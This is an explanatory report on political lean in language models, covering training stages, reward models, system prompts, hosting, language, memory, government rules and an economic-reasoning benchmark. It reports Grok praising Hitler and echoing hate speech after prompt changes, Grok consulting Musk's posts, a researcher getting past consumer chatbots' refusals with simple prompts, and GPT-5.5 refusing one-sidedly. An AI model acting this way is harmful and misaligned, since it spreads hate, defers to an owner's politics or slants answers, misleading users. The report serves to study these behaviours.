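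OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closest in their opinions to people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. The raters OpenAI described for an earlier project were mostly young and had college degrees, which suggests that raters pass on their opinions to the models. But this is only a correlation, since nobody outside OpenAI knew who had rated the commercial models. The companies' descriptions of their models were also incomplete, so the models labelled "pretraining only" may have had some fine-tuning.

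### Whether the lean comes before fine-tuning

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and five pretrained ones. On the Political Compass Test, the chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. The pretrained models scored close to the centre, but random answers would too. About 42% of the pretrained models' replies were invalid, and Rozado's own reading of a sample of replies agreed with the automatic scoring only 56% of the time.

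In free text, by contrast, Rozado (2025) found in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that pretrained models leaned mildly left and chat models leaned further left on all three of his measures. He had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then checked whether they used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "southern border". Grader models also judged the recommendations' politics and the tone towards each public figure.

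The pretrained models' centrist questionnaire scores are therefore probably misleading. The free-text results and Ceron and colleagues' work on OLMo 3 both suggest that fine-tuning strengthened an existing lean. Faulborn and colleagues' finding that pretrained models clustered around zero fits this less well, although incoherent answers could also have pulled those scores towards the centre.

Fine-tuning can also suppress partisan text. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B produced balanced summaries in response to Tam's openings. The summary on abortion access called it "a complex and sensitive topic" and gave arguments on each side. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates the two parties. Fine-tuning cut the spread of the 84 openings along this pattern to less than a third of its previous size. The pattern remained, however,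 and earlier work had shown that amplifying it could make the fine-tuned model write partisan text again.

Tam suggests that the left lean on questionnaires may arise because models are forced to choose from set answers, an objection close to that of Röttger and colleagues. This may be true of Llama 3.1 8B, but it cannot fully explain the lean of larger commercial models, because readers and auditors have also found slant in answers those models wrote freely.

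### Small datasets with wide effects

Experiments show that fine-tuning can create a political lean. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into a "LeftWingGPT" and a "RightWingGPT" using about 34,000 and 32,000 snippets of text respectively, including magazine articles, book extracts and answers written by GPT-3.5 itself. Both models moved in the intended direction. But the snippets were openly political, and a provider that wanted a neutral model would be unlikely to use such a collection by accident.

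Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that looked harmless. They used 200 economics questions with either market-friendly or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. A grader model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried smaller sets of ordinary workplace and business advice.

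| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

The business questions covered portfolio allocation, revenue forecasts and pricing. A property fund that fine-tuned a model on its own market reports could therefore unintentionally change the model's answers about crime or climate. Graders from three other providers gave nearly the same pattern of scores. Questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing produced almost no shift.

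Even the economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-wing associations relative to the original model. The shift may also have occurred simply because GPT-4.1 started left of center.

The effect was smaller in other tests. On questions from the Pew surveys, GPT-4.1's score went from 0.05 to 0.07 after left-leaning training and to 0.01 after right-leaning training. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved by only 0.09 to the left and 0.04 to the right. When the researchers mixed the economics data with an equal amount of general material, GPT-4.1 kept about half its leftward shift, but its rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas. Providers fine-tune on far more varied data, so one slanted set of answers would probably have less effect on a commercial model.

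Not every cultural association carries over into politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to favour coastal teams and another to favour southern ones. They expected the first to become liberal and the second conservative, but the two gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions.

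### Why rewarding truth might favour the left

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, asked whether training a reward model on plain facts would give it a political lean. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four sets of true and false statements, including school science and facts from Wikipedia. The 12 resulting reward models scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements matched by topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average.

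One possible cause is an accidental pattern in the data. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could score both lower because of that word alone. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only short sequences of words. Its lean was similar to the reward models' on one dataset, a collection of facts written by language models, but had no clear relation to theirs on the other three. The researchers had also removed the few openly political examples before training.

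Another possibility is that the facts favour one side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that an honest model must accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, and will therefore disagree more often with the right. If that were the main cause, the lean should be strongest on topics with a scientific consensus. In Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models, however, the extra tilt to the left was close to zero on climate change. It was largest on labour unions, although the facts in a science quiz can't settle whether unions are good for workers. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred right-wing statements.

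The third explanation is generalisation. If accurate, carefully worded statements and left-wing views on unions often come from the same kinds of writer in the pretraining text, rewarding one may raise the score of the other. This fits the mixed results across topics better than an explanation based on facts, and Graham and colleagues showed that the effects of fine-tuning on one subject can spread to others. But Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say the source of the lean is still unknown. A direct test would train the same reward models on pretraining text in which the association was reversed.

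### Caution is a separate effect

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others with warnings. Hagendorff argues that it also produces a left-wing lean, because developers define harm in terms of discrimination and exclusion and leave out values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. He may be right about what developers usually choose, but he also says that a "right-wing alignment" could stress those values. If so, the lean depends on how developers define harm and isn't inevitable.

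Versions of OLMo saved between training stages suggest that caution and political lean can arise at different stages of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a marked preference for harmless options only during preference training. A related model went through the same stages without acquiring it. Its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, while the first model's data compared replies to users. In a separate study, the political positions of the smaller OLMo 3 7B were already visible after pretraining. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

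A model's caution becomes slanted when the model applies it to one side more than the other. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. When asked for the same attack on two religions, the model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique instead. A model that hedged equally in both cases would be even-handed but not very helpful.

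Phan and colleagues therefore scored these two qualities separately and trained Qwen3-14B to improve both, with about 500 prompts for each. On the prompts meant to improve balance, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so the model could not score well by being evasive. After training, Qwen3-14B earned 61.5% of the available points for consistent framing, up from 20.9%, and 95.1% for helpfulness, up from 51.6%. GPT-5.5 earned 38.0% and 76.3%. The comparison favors Qwen3-14B because its training used the same definitions of manipulation as the test. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can reduce one-sidedness without making a model more cautious.

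### Larger models show a clearer lean

In Fulay and colleagues' study, larger reward models usually leaned further left. Differences in data cannot easily explain this, because the versions of Pythia had the same kind of pretraining and the same facts to learn from. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found a similar effect of size. It scored how consistently models' economic answers pointed left, with 0.50 expected from guessing. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for Qwen 3.

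Part of this increase comes from competence, since a small model's guesses average out to the centre. Larger models are also better at playing political roles. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, researchers gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and found wider and more polarised shifts in the larger ones.

The pattern is weaker across providers, probably because their training differs in many other ways. Peng and colleagues found that size did not strongly predict political position in their comparison, and Haller and colleagues found smaller biases in larger models. Larger size seems to make the lean produced by training easier to measure, and sometimes stronger, but it doesn't determine the direction.

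### What providers say they train for

Anthropic has published some of the traits it has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is answering so that nobody could identify Claude "as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, contrary to Hagendorff's claim that leading developers give no weight to tradition. Anthropic also wants Claude to use neutral terms, avoid unrequested opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

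OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the Spec's user-level rules, which are defaults a user can change. The Spec also discourages unnecessary caution. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, the Spec's examples let ChatGPT help someone start a tobacco company without raising ethical objections the user didn't ask about.

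These documents describe what providers intend, which they may not achieve. Hagendorff quotes Meta as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it aimed to remove bias from Llama 4. Llama 4 Maverick then came last in Anthropic's test of equal treatment.

### Why outsiders can seldom name the stage

Researchers can test OLMo 3 after each stage of training because its developer publishes the data and the intermediate versions. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish these, so outsiders can test the finished models and compare them with open ones, but can't check what they were like before fine-tuning.

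Even a pretrained version might not settle the question. Suppose a pretrained model has a lean of −4 but answers only a quarter of the questions coherently and the rest at random. Its average score will be about −1. Fine-tuning that only taught it to answer properly would bring the score to −4, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning data were left-wing. Rozado says his results cannot rule this out.

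A lean can also come from another company's model. Rozado suggests that developers may have passed on ChatGPT's lean through distillation, though he doubts that this explains every model he tested. In a consumer app, the provider's system prompt can also change the answers, so a lean that users see there may not come from training.

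## How system prompts, hosting, memory and government rules change the answers

A provider can quickly change a model's answers without retraining it, by rewriting the system prompt or changing the other material the model receives with a question, such as search results, notes from earlier chats or social media posts. The service that runs the model may also filter requests and answers.

Suppose an analyst asks about the rent cap through two products that use the same model. One product's system prompt includes an instruction to distrust the media. The other product gives the model a note from an earlier chat that the user works for a property fund. The first answer might discount newspaper reports of evictions, and the second might dwell on landlords' costs. Someone who saw only the answers could easily conclude that they came from differently trained models.

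### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

The clearest public example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X from its own account. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed that account's prompt. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

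xAI reversed the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had bypassed its review process and that it would add further checks. It also promised to publish every Grok system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. A public collection called grok-prompts appears on xAI's page there.

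In its May prompt, xAI had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025). It went further over the weekend of 4 July, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Willison reproduces both lines from the prompt xAI published.

Late on 7 July, a separate software update brought some old instructions back into the account on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies that evening. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions to find the cause and blamed three of them, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes in full. They told Grok:

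- to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct"
- to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and repeat the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The same instructions could therefore produce a harmless joke or antisemitism, depending on the thread.

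Willison first suspected the two published lines, then found that the lines xAI blamed were missing from the prompts it had published on GitHub. Anyone who relied on those prompts to learn what Grok had been told would have missed them. Wccftech reports that xAI removed the old instructions and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt fully explained the behaviour, because a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI and Bicking may both be partly right, since the instructions set off the behaviour but training affects how far a model will follow such instructions.

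xAI soon had to correct another fault. Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July according to PolitiFact, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said. By 15 July xAI had added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

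### The same questions with different prompts

Comparing Grok's posts from before and after 9 July would not separate the effect of the new prompts from that of the new model. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how The New York Times separated them. The newspaper sent 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but with the 6 July prompt it named the left.

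By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData (2025). That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. An average would therefore hide most of the change, although some of the movement could be random.

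A business version of Grok without xAI's added instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. This is good evidence that the public Grok's shift on economic questions came from its prompt. A fund that used Grok on X that month could have received different economic views than a fund that used the API.

OpenAI's models can also give one-sided political answers. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

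OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps did decline to answer the question. Parikh later got round their restrictions with simple prompts and received largely similar recommendations. The restrictions seem to hide the models' preferences without removing them.

Grok's recommendations also depended on web search. Without it, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With search, its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. These sources may have shaped its recommendations, or an existing bias may have led Grok to search for sources that supported them.

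The researchers also found that some of the Grok requests contained extra instructions that the customer couldn't see. So an API customer who leaves the system prompt empty can't be sure that the model receives no instructions.

### DeepSeek R1 on two services

The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. DeepSeek has released the weights of its R1 model, so other companies can host it. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's paid service for accessing many models. They asked both versions and six other systems 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics.

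Two grader models scored each answer from 1 (neutral or direct) to 10 (strongly biased, evasive or censored). The researchers then measured how far each system's score was from the average of the others. If R1 scored 8 on a question and the other systems averaged 3, its deviation would be 5. The researchers also used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distances between the lists.

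On both measures, R1 on DeepSeek's service stood out from the other systems in every category of question, while R1 on Amazon's service did not. The two versions were almost indistinguishable on 100 questions about sensitive US topics. A general difference in quality between the services would probably have affected both sets of questions, which suggests that the cause is more specific to China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found a similar pattern at Meta, whose own chatbot was evasive about the company while the openly released Llama 4 was not.

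A filter or a hidden instruction on DeepSeek's service is the most likely explanation, but the researchers could not inspect the service. DeepSeek and Amazon may also have been running different versions of R1. Amazon's version could still have had political restrictions that the test missed, because the test flagged a system only if it differed from the others much more than they normally differed from one another.

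Training probably accounts for some of R1's restrictions. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, cites research that found R1's censorship in models distilled from it. Ko also tested R1 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts, and R1 failed all ten questions about Taiwan. An analyst who moves R1 to another host may therefore remove only some of its restrictions.

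### Chinese and English answers

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models repeat the Chinese state's positions more in Chinese or in English. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, found such repetition almost entirely in Chinese. They turned each of 1,200 news stories from Taiwan AI Labs' monitoring platform into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about layoffs at one factory became a question about the effects of corporate layoffs.

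R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. GPT-4o graded the answers on five features of propaganda, such as slogans and the handling of dissent, and labelled an answer propaganda if it showed even one of them weakly.

| Answers labelled as propaganda | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
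|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |

Language made much more difference than the provider. In Simplified Chinese, GPT-4o applied the label to 82 of R1's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's. In English, it applied the label to one of R1's answers and two of o3-mini-high's. On the economy and finance, it labeled 7.8% of R1's answers and 9.8% of o3-mini-high's in Simplified Chinese, and none from either model in English. An analyst who asks about Chinese markets in Chinese can't avoid the problem just by choosing an American provider.

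Anti-American framing appeared only in R1's answers. GPT-4o found it in 5.0% of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese, 2.4% in Traditional Chinese and 0.4% in English, and in none of o3-mini-high's answers. A human annotator checked a sample of R1's answers and confirmed 80% of GPT-4o's propaganda labels and 90% of its anti-American labels.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten direct questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided a list of phrases associated with Beijing's position. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Two other Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5, each passed one fewer question in English than in Chinese, while MiniMax M2 passed one more. Two more models, including R1, failed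 every question in both languages.

Ko suggests that developers may have tuned Chinese models to promote Beijing's views to foreigners, but concedes that this is speculative. Even the gap for DeepSeek Chat is weak evidence. Ko reports it as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but uses a test that is unreliable when few answers differ. Only four questions got different results in the two languages, and all four were worse in English. If language made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to be worse in either language, and the chance of all four being worse in the same language would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

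The two studies also measure different things. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of propaganda in answers to general questions, most of them unrelated to Taiwan. Ko's test measures agreement with Taiwan's account of its status. An answer that only described the dispute could fail for not acknowledging Taiwan's sovereignty or for quoting Beijing's "One China principle". A model could therefore write hardly any propaganda about factory layoffs in English and still fail every English question about Taiwan, as R1 did.

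R1 is the only model that both studies tested, and it showed no language gap in Ko's test. The apparent conflict comes mainly from DeepSeek Chat, which Huang and colleagues did not test. To resolve it, researchers would have to put both sets of questions to the same models, in all three versions and through the same host.

### What ChatGPT's memory changes

ChatGPT can use details from earlier conversations even if the user never asked it to remember them. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested whether this affects its political answers. Their preliminary results appear in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

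The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, voting advice, local election news and the effects of government policies such as tariffs. With the memory setting hidden, two grader models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

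ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers first measured how much two answers without memory differed from each other, then checked whether answers with and without memory differed more. If two answers without memory were typically 0.5 points apart, and an answer with memory was typically 0.6 points from one without, memory would account for only 0.1 of the 0.6 points. The measured effect of memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

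That figure covers changes in either direction. The average shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. Most users would not notice a shift that small, which is equivalent to only one answer in 12 moving by a single point.

An average this small can still include large individual changes. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, and both used memory. Most of the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

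The audit may understate how far ChatGPT tailors its answers. Even with memory off, models often have access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the baseline was not fully anonymous. The measured effect is much smaller than the swing Törnberg and Schimmel found when a prompt called the user a conservative Republican. A stated political identity seems to affect answers far more than what ChatGPT learns from ordinary chats.

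### What governments require

Government rules can affect both training and deployment. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that US federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

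A provider can comply by disclosing such judgements, for example through its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025 guidance on applying the order, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain the provider's acceptable use rules, model documentation, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers.

The argument for the order is that a government should know which instructions shape the advice it pays for, and Grok showed how much a few lines of instructions can matter. Only the lines that xAI published could have met the disclosure test. But the order bans only judgements built in intentionally, so it may not cover a political bias that a model picked up from its training data. Diversity, equity and inclusion is the only ideology the neutrality rule names, which gives agencies a reason to look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias.

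The dispute continued in early December 2026, when Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance seems to make an exception for the one developer who has been "caught doing it".

China's rules apply to services for the general public, not just to government purchases. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that is false or discriminatory, incites subversion of state power, or endangers national security. Providers must take steps to make answers accurate, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment.

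The Chinese government defends the measures as a way to develop AI while protecting national security and the public interest. Some of the bans, such as those on discrimination and incitement to terrorism, would have support in many countries. The main objection is that the political bans can conflict with the duty to be accurate, because a provider that fears a penalty has good reason to block a truthful answer. Ko notes, for example, that from Beijing's legal perspective, discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty falls under the bans on subversion and threats to national security.

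The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so Amazon would not have to apply them to customers elsewhere. This could help explain why R1 answered differently on the two services, although Arbabi and Kerschbaum did not test for a legal cause.

Filtering can also leave gaps in an analyst's data. In Ko's test, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error instead of an answer to several questions, including one about the date of Taiwan's National Day. If software sent hundreds of questions about Asian companies and skipped every error, Taiwanese firms could be missing from the results without anyone noticing.

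### What to record so that a result can be repeated

An analyst who writes only "we asked Grok" or "we asked DeepSeek" leaves out most of what could have affected the answer. A colleague would need at least these details to repeat the test:

| Detail | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name shown by the API or app, with any date | xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 within days of changing the prompt |
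| Access route | App or API, and the company hosting the model | R1 answered questions about China differently on two services |
| System prompt | The full text, or a note that the provider's prompt was not visible | The lines xAI blamed were missing from its published prompts |
| Memory setting | On or off, and whether web search was on | Grok mostly declined to pick candidates without search |
| Date | Day, time and time zone | Grok's faulty instructions were live for only 16 hours |

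The analyst should also save the exact question, in the language it was asked in, and every answer, including refusals and error messages. If a later run gives a different result, the analyst can look for the cause by changing one setting at a time. Some causes will stay hidden, because a provider can alter a filter or an unseen instruction without changing the model's name. Repeating a few saved questions on every new run would at least show that something had changed.

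## Whether political lean distorts judgements about economic cause and effect

If a model's political lean affects its economic forecasts, an analyst who asks only what a rent cap would do could get a political judgement presented as fact. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing 20 models' predictions with published research findings. Most were more accurate when the finding suited supporters of government intervention than when it suited supporters of free markets. However, a model with no political lean could also show much of that difference.

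### Predicting the direction of an effect

The findings come from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by largely the same researchers. They used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical papers, each of which appeared first as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research and then in one of eight leading economics or finance journals.

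A finding consists of a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and the sign of the effect. The test gives the model everything except the sign, which the model has to predict. One question is about a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession. The model can answer that employment rose, that it fell, that there was no statistically significant effect ("none"), or that the effect varied between groups or methods ("mixed"). The correct answer is the preferred result reported in the paper, so a question based on another study of the same policy might have a different correct answer.

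Three economics professors checked 206 of the extracted findings. They approved 86.6% of those that had passed the benchmark's automatic filter. The other 13.4% had some flaw, though not necessarily a wrong sign.

Lee and colleagues identified the politically contested cases by asking four models (GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) which sign of effect supporters of each of two viewpoints would expect. Supporters of the intervention-oriented view favour government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance. Supporters of the market-oriented view favour market outcomes, individual responsibility and limited government. The two groups would disagree about what a higher minimum wage does to employment, for instance, but both would expect an oil price shock to raise inflation.

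A case counted as contested if at least three of the four models gave the two viewpoints different signs and the majority votes for the two viewpoints differed. That left 1,056 cases, or 10.1% of the total. The published result matched the intervention-oriented expectation in 507 of them ("intervention findings"), the market-oriented one in 371 ("market findings"), and neither in the remaining 178.

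### Two measures of bias

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on intervention findings minus its accuracy on market findings. The directional error score is the share of a model's wrong answers that match the intervention side's expectation minus the share that match the market side's. If a model makes 100 errors, of which 45 match the intervention side, 35 match the market side and 20 match neither, its score is (45 − 35)/100, or +10%.

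| Model | Accuracy on intervention findings | Accuracy on market findings | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
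| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models, although a third Claude model, Haiku 4.5, had a gap of +12.8 points. All 20 models were less accurate on contested cases than on the others. Closed models, which customers can only use through a provider's service rather than download, averaged 60.8% accuracy on contested cases and 74.5% on the rest.

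The gap varied widely by field. It was largest in healthcare (+20.9 points) and in welfare and redistribution (+18.0), smaller in labour and financial regulation, and slightly reversed in taxation (−1.0). A general preference for government would not explain why taxation differs. But some fields have few cases, with about 100 in healthcare and fewer than 80 in taxation, so a few unusual papers could change these figures considerably.

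### What base rates alone would produce

Intervention findings make up 57.7% of the 878 cases in which one side was right. Now imagine a model that knows the answer to 40% of these questions and guesses the rest. It guesses the intervention side's answer 57.7% of the time, exactly as often as that answer is right in the data. Its accuracy would be:

- on intervention findings, 40% + 60% × 57.7% = 74.6%
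- on market findings, 40% + 60% × 42.3% = 65.4%

The gap is about 9 points, slightly more than the closed models' average, even though the model does not overestimate how often the intervention side is right. Its directional error score is zero because it wrongly gives the market answer for about 129 intervention findings and the intervention answer for about 129 market findings.

Changing how often the imaginary model guesses the intervention side's answer shows how the two measures differ:

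| How often it guesses the intervention answer | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −15.5% |
| 57.7% | +9 | 0% |
| 65% | +18 | +15.2% |

A model that guessed each side equally often would have no accuracy gap, but it would predict intervention-side results less often than they occur. When the data are uneven, no model that guesses can score zero on both the accuracy gap and the directional error score. The directional error score is the better test of whether a model predicts intervention-side results too often.

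The closed models have little bias by that test. Their average of +2.3% means about six more errors towards the intervention side than towards the market side, out of roughly 273. The open models' average of +7.3% means about 26 more, out of 350. When Lee and colleagues ran 16 of the models three more times, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Grok models, the averages were +0.9% for the closed models and +4.5% for the open ones. Chance could easily move a single model's score by five percentage points, but Qwen 3 8B's +16.9% is too large to dismiss as chance.

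Unlike the real models, the imaginary model never answers "none" or "mixed". When a real model wrongly gives one of those answers, the error usually counts for neither side but still enters the total, which pulls the score towards zero. A model could also hedge more often on market findings than on intervention findings, which would widen its accuracy gap without changing the number of errors towards either side.

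The calculation also doesn't prove that the real models are unbiased. They were not told that the intervention side was right 57.7% of the time, so any tendency to guess that side must come from their training. They may have learned it from the research itself, or they may have a political lean that happens to match the data, and these scores can't show which.

### Difficulty, labels and the literature

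Lee and colleagues tested whether market findings were simply harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate each case's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired intervention and market findings from the same field with the same rating. The gap fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 points, though this check used an earlier version of the labels. In a separate analysis of the corrected data that adjusted for the model, field, difficulty and sign of the effect, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for intervention findings as for market findings.

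Matching answers the objection about difficulty well, but it doesn't answer the one about base rates. After matching, 18 of the 20 models had a positive directional error score. But the matched sample has equal numbers of intervention and market findings, and on such a sample the hypothetical model that guesses the intervention answer 57.7% of the time would score about +15%. Its score would differ from before only because the mix of questions had changed.

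Adjusting for the sign of the effect matters because models predict increases more accurately than decreases. Across the 19 models tested in *EconCausal*, accuracy was 77.6% for increases and 64.0% for decreases. If intervention findings were more often increases, models could be more accurate on them for reasons unrelated to politics. The adjustment reduced the estimated advantage by only about a tenth, so the sign explains little of it.

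The political labels are a weaker point, because language models assigned them. A model's answer about what an interventionist would expect may partly reflect its own predictions. "Intervention findings" would then include many results that models rate as plausible, and models would predict those better. Lee and colleagues kept the published result out of the labelling prompt but included the paper's title, which can give the result away or help a model recall the paper.

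The main evidence that the labels are reliable is a check by two economics professors, who reviewed 126 cases. Measured against the experts' judgements, the labels were 93.6% and 98.4% accurate, and the experts agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. This makes it unlikely that most of the labels are wrong. But a sample of 126 is too small to rule out wrong labels concentrated in one field or on one side, and even a few could affect the closed models' directional score, which depends on about six errors.

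The published literature might itself be politically biased. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects than teams that opposed it. If interventionist economists' politics influenced their results in the same way, some of the answers that EconCausal treats as correct would reflect that influence.

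That experiment is weak evidence for the objection. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. After correction, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

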